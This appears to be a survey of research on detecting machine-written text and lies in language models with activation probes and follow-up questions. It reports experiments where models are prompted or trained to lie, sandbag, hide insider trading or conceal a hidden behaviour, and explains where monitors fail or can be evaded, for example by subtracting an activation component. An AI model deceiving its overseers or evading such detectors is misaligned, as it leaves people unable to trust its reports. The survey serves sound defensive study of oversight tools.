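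Some of this similarity may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the lab behind texts from 34 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, including texts from two models released after it, but it almost never named the exact version of a recent model. It and two other strong models each attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. One of them, Fable 5.2, correctly named Moonshot for 93% and 77% of the texts from the two previous Kimi releases.

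Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and a separate analysis of style found a similar shift in Kimi's writing. The model can also default to naming a familiar lab when it can't identify the writer, so misattribution alone would be weak evidence of distillation. If distillation is the cause, a detector trained on Claude's outputs would already have been trained on a style like Kimi K3's, even without any Kimi K3 text.

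Some evidence also points to a signature shared more widely among language models. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found that simple linear classifiers on a language model's representations needed fewer than 100 examples to come close to their best performance. These classifiers also did better than other detectors on data unlike their training data. They probably could not memorise many separate marks from so few examples, although the common direction they found could still reflect similar training across models rather than machine generation itself.

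The earlier comparison of tuned and untuned models supports that interpretation. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations of human openings but only 9.2% of the untuned models' continuations. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Since machines wrote both sets, these detectors mostly recognise the effects of tuning, which are closer to a component-level signature than to a process-level one.

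The paper also shows that much of this signature can be removed. For each tuned model, it takes the average difference between the activations of the tuned and untuned versions and subtracts that component while the tuned model writes. Twenty-five examples were enough to estimate the difference. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of eleven models, and two detectors that weren't used to choose the component also flagged every model less often. For two of the other three models, Pangram's rate fell by less than 6 points, so even this shared signature does not take the same form in every model.

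## Do lie and deception probes detect lying, or the way their training examples were made?

Most published probes seem to respond both to whether a statement is true and to how researchers produced the training examples, for instance by telling the model to lie. The two usually coincide in tests, which helps many probes reach an AUROC above 0.9. When researchers built tests where the two conflicted, many probes rated false answers as more honest than true ones. A 2026 probe largely avoided this because its training examples separated truth from obedience. But it detects false statements, which are only one way to deceive.

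### False statements, lies, deception and role-play

A false answer is a lie only if the model knows the true one, so a lie detector needs evidence of what the model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use a practical substitute for this belief. They ask the model each question five times with an ordinary assistant prompt and treat the answer it gives consistently as its "default belief". They count any statement that contradicts this answer as a lie.

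Deception means causing a false belief, and a true statement can do that. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it implied that he had never held one himself, which was false.

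In role-play, a model can say something false without deceiving anyone. For example, a user who asks a model to play a flat-earther expects it to say that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues still count such statements as lies, because false content can harm users whatever its cause. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead treats it as a false alarm when a probe flags harmless fiction or role-play. A probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther has therefore missed a lie under the first definition but is correct under the second.

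### How to build a probe

A developer first collects text labelled honest or dishonest. The model may write this text, or the developer may write it and insert it as if the model had written it. The developer then runs the text through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. The two 7-billion-parameter models in one early study produce 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

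The next step is to find a direction that separates the two classes. Logistic regression does this by adjusting the weights *w* and constant *b* in the earlier formula, σ(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*). A simpler method sets *w* to the average activations on dishonest examples minus the average on honest ones. With either method, if every dishonest example follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of dishonesty.

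Most probes score a response by averaging over its tokens. If four tokens score 0.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.75. Another 16 tokens scoring 0.2 each would lower it to 0.31, even though the response still contains the token that scored 2.4. Some probes therefore read only the last token, or the marker that ends the model's turn.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many dishonest responses if that threshold is strict. If honest and dishonest scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of dishonest responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At the same false alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56%, and one with an AUROC of 0.80 catches 13%.

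### Probes for true and false statements

In an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, giving hydrogen, for example, the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

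The classifier's average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for the other. It reached only 54% with features from BERT, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. The models were reading statements that someone else had written. Despite the title, the experiment therefore measured how well a classifier can tell true statements from false ones, not how well it can detect a model lying.

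*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt these probes on a larger model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

| Topic tested | Original statements | Negations, with no negations in training | Negations, with the originals and another topic's negations in training |
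|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most of the results in the third column are worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned something that indicates truth in ordinary statements but often indicates falsehood in negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated. A second direction also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement contains a negation. Suppose a true affirmative statement has the value +1 on the general direction and +2 on the second, while a false one has −1 and −2. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might give the directions weights of 1 and 2. A true negated statement has the values +1 and −2, so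 it scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and a false one scores +3. The probe misclassifies every negated statement, although the general direction alone would classify them all correctly.

*Truth is Universal* addresses this by training on both kinds of statement and estimating the two directions separately. The probe was then tested on 52 scenarios in which a model generated lies after being given some context. A summary of the paper gives an accuracy of 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression, and its conference slides give 93.8%. This is evidence that a truth direction learned from short factual statements can help detect lies.

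Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and minimises

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²,

where *p* is the probe's probability that a statement is true. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be near 0. A probe can satisfy both by giving every affirmative statement a 1 and every negated one a 0, whatever the facts. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this at the last layer, with averages of 0.97 and 0.04, and their accuracy on truth was between 50% and 57%.

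Adding negations to the training data fixes only the problem of negation. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe might still learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online" rather than just "true". Researchers can't easily rule these out, because they need training statements that are indisputably true, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to verify.

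They add that an accurate probe does not necessarily reveal the model's beliefs. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. A probe can likewise extract information that the model never uses in that form. One way to test this is to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, Marks and Tegmark found that such changes caused a model to treat false statements as true and vice versa. This is good evidence that models use something close to a truth direction, at least for simple facts.

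### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood. They trained a probe on pairs of examples in which the model makes the same factual statement, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe has to identify the prompt from only an opening such as "The blue whale is the…"

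Natarajan and colleagues tested the probe on much richer situations. Yoo and Skapars (2026) describe several of the datasets in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. In one, a model acting as a trader decides whether to report honestly that it used insider information. In another, the model has already hidden this fact, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no insider information. In a third, called sandbagging, the model follows an instruction to underperform on some tasks. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 for the probe on datasets such as sandbagging and insider trading.

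The probe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it on another model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. They also trained 16 targeted probes, each with a pair of prompts for one kind of deception, such as concealment, evasion or an overt lie. The table gives AUROCs for some of the datasets, including MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

| Dataset | General honest/dishonest prompts | Best targeted prompts |
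|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: repeating a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: lying about a known fact | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged only 0.721. Further tests suggest that the choice isn't just luck. When they split each dataset in half, the same targeted probe did best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

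The activations usually contained the information needed for detection. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The problem was therefore that probes failed to transfer from one kind of deception to another. However, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use artifacts of how the dataset was collected, so these high scores don't prove that the probes detected deception itself.

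Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, training facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content.

The result supports a weaker conclusion, because the method puts the same facts in both classes and changing them was therefore unlikely to matter much. The prompt is the only systematic difference between the classes, so changing it changes what the probe learns. The probe may learn to detect an intention to deceive, or it may learn to detect an instruction to play a dishonest person. The researchers supply the model's words in the training examples, so the model doesn't choose to lie in them.

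In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies correctly treated it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. The general probe also flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing.

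Scores from the targeted probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, while scores from probes trained on harmless behaviour, such as joking, formed a separate group. The 16 kinds of deception therefore don't each have their own signature. The similarity could come from a shared intention or from the similar form of the prompts.

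### When every lie shares a template

The probe in *Rift* had an AUROC of 1.0 for all six combinations of training and test subject, but the prompt template could explain this apparently perfect transfer. Every lie followed an instruction to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A detector of this template alone, which is an artifact of how the examples were collected, would also have scored 1.0.

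A later experiment added a second template for producing lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other within the same model family had an average AUROC of 0.873. The probes detected something common to both templates, but it need not be dishonesty, since both prompts ask the model to mislead someone.

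*Rift* also proposes a measure that needs no training. It arranges the activations for all the tokens in a matrix and calculates

1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values).

The singular values measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, so the result is higher when the activations are spread over more than eight directions. The idea is that a model that knows the truth while stating something else has to represent both the truth and what it states. This would be a process-level signature of lying, because it follows from what lying is.

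The experiment tested this by comparing a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger with one trained to give the same wrong answers every time. The first model scored 0.165 when it answered wrongly and 0.076 when it answered correctly, and the second scored 0.077. The comparison was meant to control for wrongness, but only the first model's wrong answers came after a trigger. The measure rises with the length of the text, so the extra trigger text may account for some or all of the difference.

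In a separate test with the fiction game, *Rift* padded the honest prompts with a repeated filler word to match the length of the dishonest ones. Every lie still scored higher than the corresponding honest answer, so the number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation. However, a repeated word adds less variety than an instruction to invent a story. The bluffing game is better evidence because its control was a cooperative game with a prompt of nearly the same length. Every lie again scored higher than the corresponding honest answer, on 24 facts for one model and 11 for another.

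The direction that separated lies from honest answers was less successful when used to change the activations. Adding it did not make a model tell coherent lies in any of eight cases, and subtracting it did not make a lying model tell the truth. This result would be expected if the direction represented the template, although a direction can also be easy to detect in the activations without controlling what the model says.

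### Personas that assert falsehoods

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most direct test of how probes respond to false cues. They asked three language models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once with an ordinary assistant prompt and once with a prompt for one of 15 personas who would get the answer wrong, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a Harry Potter wizard. They kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered incorrectly.

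These answers alone are a poor test because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can label them from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the same persona prompt. A probe then had to classify "the Moon landing was real" as true, for example, even when the model was playing a conspiracy theorist.

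They also built three tests in which another property points the wrong way:

- In the likelihood test, a scoring rule and worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false but need not say it.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. If the rule requires square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11].

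The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. True answers should score as more honest than false ones, so an AUROC of 0 means that a probe scores every false answer as more honest than every true one.

| Probe's training examples | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
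| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

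The honest/dishonest instruction probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, did well with the original prompts but worse than chance when the prompts were the same, probably because it had relied on the difference between them. The performance of the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt barely changed, as one would expect, since the prompt had never helped it tell true answers from false ones.

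All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the compliance test. The exception learned from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and reversed true and false answers on most personas, so its success on this test doesn't show that it detects lying. A model trained to be honest usually breaks a rule when it says something false, which may be why the probes treat disobedience as a sign of dishonesty. This would also explain the Boeing example, where the truthful answer went against the instructions.

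Probes trained on the same examples can learn different cues on different models. The probe trained on paired answers to the same prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. A developer therefore can't tell from the training data alone which cue a probe has learned.

The researchers trained the new probe on affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They also added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, one prompt combines an instruction to always answer "No" with the question of whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both possible answers and labels "Yes" as honest. Because the honest answer disobeys the instruction in these examples, the probe can't rely on obedience as a sign of honesty.

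Adding these questions raised the AUROC with the same persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, even without the chemical elements in the ordinary statements. The perfect scores on the other tests are less surprising, since the researchers designed the training data with those cues in mind. The persona test is similar in one respect, because its prompt also pushes the model towards the false answer. But generalising from city locations to medieval medicine and conspiracy theories is a large step, which is hard to explain unless the probe learned something fairly general about truth.

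With the same persona prompt, the probe's average AUROC was 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The probe did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about these fictional worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one.

There may be other cues that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.171 with the same persona prompt. The model may also be answering the follow-up question in character, so that when it plays a conspiracy theorist and says the Moon landing was real, it then says it lied.

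### Deception without a false statement

A probe that finds falsehoods may still miss a misleading truth. Berger first checked whether models can deceive this way. He gave three models 97 questions, each with an honest, a false and a misleading but not false reply, and told them to deceive without lying. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading reply 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected from random guessing.

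He then trained two versions of each probe on true and false statements, one using the bare statements and the other using the same statements as answers to questions. He tested the probes on all three kinds of reply. The table shows how many replies each probe flagged.

| Model | Form of training and test text | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
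| Llama | Answers to questions | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma | Answers to questions | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral | Answers to questions | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

With bare statements, the probes caught far fewer misleading replies than lies. Including the question helped considerably and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that false statements are easier to recognise as deceptive in a dialogue, so a probe trained on dialogues may learn something closer to deception.

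A simpler explanation is that the misleading replies' low probability affected the probes' scores. Many of these replies don't answer the question. For example, one reply to a question about what hippopotamuses eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Such a reply is improbable, and von Klinski and colleagues found that several probes respond to probability. Berger also inserted the replies himself for this test, without telling the model to deceive, so the activations may not contain any intention to deceive. Comparing misleading replies with honest ones that are equally irrelevant would help separate these explanations.

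### Why do some probes transfer better than others?

Yoo and Skapars looked for the parts of a model's activations that carry over from one kind of deception to another. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using role-played scenarios with a chance to lie, and tested it on the two insider-trading datasets and sandbagging. They first represented the activations using their top 100 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them.

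A search then added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved results on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-played scenarios. The search usually kept 8 to 15 components. The last column of the table shows the results when a language model chose the components instead, by reading examples from the role-played scenarios and judging which contrasts seemed general.

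| New dataset | All activations | Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On the third dataset, which is about denying insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. This matches the invented example of mark S and property P, where the best classifier for the training data did not use the feature that would have worked on new sources.

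One component that helped on both the sandbagging and insider trading reporting datasets contrasts denial and deflection with giving details, which could plausibly be a general feature of deception. Another component that helped on both contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, which has no obvious connection to lying. A component can therefore transfer for reasons that are hard to interpret, and the language model's judgement is an imperfect guide.

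No component was in the final selection for all three datasets, and the two datasets about insider trading had none in common. This is only weak evidence against a single direction for deception. One might expect the search to keep finding such a direction, but several components can carry overlapping information, and the search drops any that add little to those already chosen.

### One representation or several cues?

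These results have two main interpretations. Models may have a general representation of dishonesty that the probes capture poorly, or the probes may detect several unrelated cues, such as an instruction to lie, an improbable answer or disobedience, each of which happens to accompany the lies in some datasets.

Random error can't explain the worst results. A probe that captured the right representation with a lot of random error would have an AUROC closer to 0.5. To get 0.07 on the compliance test or 37% accuracy on negated facts, a probe must be reliably detecting something that is negatively correlated with the correct label. The second interpretation easily explains these reversals, as well as why the wording of the prompt matters so much and why probes can score almost perfectly within one dataset and poorly on another.

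The probes' successes are harder to explain by the way their training examples were made. A probe trained on examples about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements could rank the answers of 15 very different personas, even when both answers had the same prompt. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements could classify lies that a model generated in unfamiliar scenarios. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how a model treated true and false statements. A single accidental cue probably doesn't explain all of these results.

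Both interpretations can be true if a probe mixes a general signal with a cue. Suppose truth adds 1 to a probe's honesty score and falsehood subtracts 1, while obedience adds 2 and disobedience subtracts 2. When the true answer is the obedient one, it scores 3 and the false answer scores −3. When the true answer is disobedient, it scores −1 and the false answer scores 1, so the probe rates the false answer as more honest. Training examples that separate truth from obedience can remove the cue and leave the general signal, as von Klinski and colleagues seem to have done.

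However, the general signal in these experiments represents whether a statement is true by the model's usual standards. There is much less evidence for a general representation of the intention to deceive. In most experiments reported to show one, researchers tell the model to deceive, so the results can't distinguish the intention from the instruction.

One way to separate lying from the instruction to lie is to train a model to lie without being told to. *Did You Lie*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), describes 13 such models, with evidence from their written reasoning that they still believed the truth. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse when the lying came from training. This is consistent with the detectors having relied partly on the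 instruction, although training a model to lie may also change how it represents the truth.

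## Can a lie detector built on one language model be used on another?

A probe's weights usually don't work on another model, because the activations they multiply play different roles in different models. Researchers can instead train a new probe the same way on the new model, or estimate a mapping between the two models' activations. Both methods often detect lies that researchers prompted, though results vary widely between models. A detector that uses only a model's answers to fixed questions can be applied to another model unchanged. An early one worked surprisingly well on other models, but a later version failed on lies that came from training. Researchers don't yet know whether any of these detectors would catch a model that deceives on its own initiative, because they have few confirmed cases to test them on.

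### Why the weights don't carry over

Qwen3-4B has 2,560 activations per token at each layer and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. OLMo 3 7B also has 4,096, but that isn't enough for a Llama probe to work on it, because nothing in training makes its seventeenth activation play the same role as Llama's. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between truthfulness scores for the internal parts of two unrelated models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, before any attempt to align them.

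Fine-tuning preserves much of a model's internal layout, so a probe trained on one fine-tuned version can sometimes work on another. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour that were trained on one fine-tuned model and tested on another performed above chance in all 30 pairings.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

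To move a probe from model A to model B, researchers run both models on the same neutral text and fit a linear map *M* that predicts A's activations from B's:

*h*_A ≈ *M* *h*_B + *b*.

The old probe's score, *w*ᵀ*h*_A, is then approximately (*M*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*h*_B plus a constant, so the new weights are *M*ᵀ*w*, the rule given in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). Suppose A has two activations and its probe gives them weights of 1 and 2. If A's first activation roughly equals B's second, and A's second roughly equals B's first minus B's third, the weights for B are 2, 1 and −2. Calculating them requires no examples of lies from B.

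*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested the idea on six models from four families, using maps that were fitted to 600 neutral sentences and could only rotate the activations. Probes for the truth of answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.82 on the new model, compared with 0.87 for a probe of the same type trained directly on it. More flexible maps fitted the neutral sentences better but transferred the probes less well.

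A probe trained on about 21 labelled examples from the new model would have matched the transferred probe. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining whenever the original texts are still available, and see mapping as a fallback for when the texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

Transfer was worse when the label depended on what the new model would do. For predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, one type of probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models gave in on different prompts. Whether a model is lying also depends on that model's behaviour, so this result is probably a better guide to lie detection than the TruthfulQA result.

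*Rift* describes a method that replaces each list of activations with its similarities to the activations for a set of reference texts. With this method, a probe trained on one family of small models detected role-played lies in two other families with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the prompt template also changed, which is the fairer test. The experiments used few facts.

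### Repeating the recipe

The alternative is to train a new probe on each model, using the same training examples and fitting method. Cooney, Africa and Irving did this in *Did You Lie* for 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They chose the layer and classifier settings separately for each model, using a validation set of prompted lies. They then tested each probe on trivia questions that its model could answer correctly, with 64 prompts encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lies.

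The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models. This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest. Random guessing would score 0.5. One probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on answers to "did you lie?".

| Model | Instruction probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
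| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Median of all models | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Detection tends to improve with capability, but this trend does not reliably predict how well a probe will work on any single model. The instruction probe did worse on Qwen3-32B than on the smaller Qwen3-14B. The two recipes gave very different results on Gemma 4, so a developer who had tried only the "did you lie?" probe might have concluded that the model's lies were hard to detect.

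A detector's measured performance also depends on how its threshold is set. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the original instruction-probe experiment, they found that its code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on one set of role-played lies from 96% to 73.2%.

The choice of layer seems to matter less. Natarajan and colleagues found that it explained 2.7% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 5.8% on Llama 3.3 70B, though they compared only a few layers.

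Training examples are easiest to reuse when their labels don't depend on the model. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts. About half contain a falsehood that a reader can identify from the transcript alone, such as an assistant misreporting a result it has just received. They used these transcripts to train probes on nine models. Other models or the researchers had written most of the transcripts. In their main test, detecting covert sabotage by AI agents, every type of probe did much worse on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on larger ones.

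A recipe for building probes can also have the same weaknesses on different models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), how well probes transferred from one kind of lie to another followed a similar pattern on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on Llama 3.3 70B, where they missed lies told to please the user. But the weaknesses can also differ between models, so each new probe needs its own tests. In the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the "did you lie?" recipe produced a probe that seemed to treat disobedience as a sign of lying on Llama 3.3 70B but not on Gemma 4.

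### Asking unrelated questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a lie detector that uses a model's answers instead of its activations. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed list of 48 yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one to where it was before the question. It then passes the answers, coded as zeros and ones, to a logistic regression classifier.

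Half the questions concern lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other fourteen have no clear answer, one of which is in an invented language. Because every model gets the same questions, each number the classifier receives always corresponds to the same question, and the classifier can be used on a new model without changing its weights.

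They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, using 1,792 lies and honest answers that they had prompted. They then tested it elsewhere without retraining:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, four versions | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B, prompted to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B, prompted to lie | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie, four versions | 0.75 to 1.00 |
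| LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie, five versions | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 lying to reach a goal, such as a sale | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The fine-tuned models had no instruction to lie, so the classifier can't have relied only on traces of such an instruction. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised the last result to 0.74. Some tests also needed a different threshold, and finding it required labelled lies.

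The classifier seems to detect a disposition to keep lying. Its score correlated with how often the model lied in later answers (0.84 to 0.96, depending on the type of question). It raised false alarms when the model had been instructed to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when the model had been instructed to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's answers with false ones, the classifier still classified the model as honest.

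These models are now old. Cooney and colleagues tried a similar method on recent ones, using 50 questions and the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The method's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.81. They trained a new classifier for each model, so they tested the method, not whether one classifier works on many models. They also couldn't use it on models whose reasoning can't be switched off.

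The method failed on models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. AUROC fell from 0.93 on prompted lies to 0.62, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman, adapts its answers accordingly, and denies knowing the user's gender. When a prompt produced the same behaviour in an ordinary model, AUROC was still only 0.65 to 0.70, so the kind of lie, as well as the training, seems to affect detection.

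The fine-tuned models in the 2023 study had learned to lie in answer to every question, so a detector of continued lying should work well on them. There is no reason to expect a model that hides one fact to answer unrelated questions differently. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 on prompted lies about a single topic.

### Asking "did you lie?"

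Asking a model whether it lied is simpler than using a lie detector, but the model can lie again. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked whether it had just told one. Models can also confess falsely. When asked about hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

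Cooney and colleagues told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked the models which country a city was in, then asked "did you lie?" and trained a probe on the activations at the yes-or-no answer. Since "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer, the probe can't rely on that word alone.

The "did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the models trained to hide a behaviour, down from 0.81 on prompted lies. It still did better than the instruction probe (0.52) and the unrelated questions (0.50). The probe failed on the model trained to hide that it knew the user's gender, but reached 0.85 when a prompt produced the same behaviour, so the failure probably comes from the fine-tuning.

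*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before applying a probe. This greatly improved lie detection on one of three datasets for Llama, but made detection worse on Qwen.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same kind of hidden behaviour. They inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers to a follow-up question and used the difference between the probe's two scores. AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight models they tested, seven of which were trained by Cooney and colleagues and one by their own team. A much simpler measure, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It requires no trained weights, so a user can apply it to any model whose token probabilities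 are available.

### Induced and spontaneous deception

Nearly all these lies came from an instruction, an assigned role or deliberate fine-tuning. The greater concern is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they can't measure how well a detector finds it.

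Role-play is one reason to doubt that a model's false statement is a lie. One prompt from the MASK benchmark asks the model to play a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but also described its character's posture and expression, as if writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it may not intend to deceive anyone.

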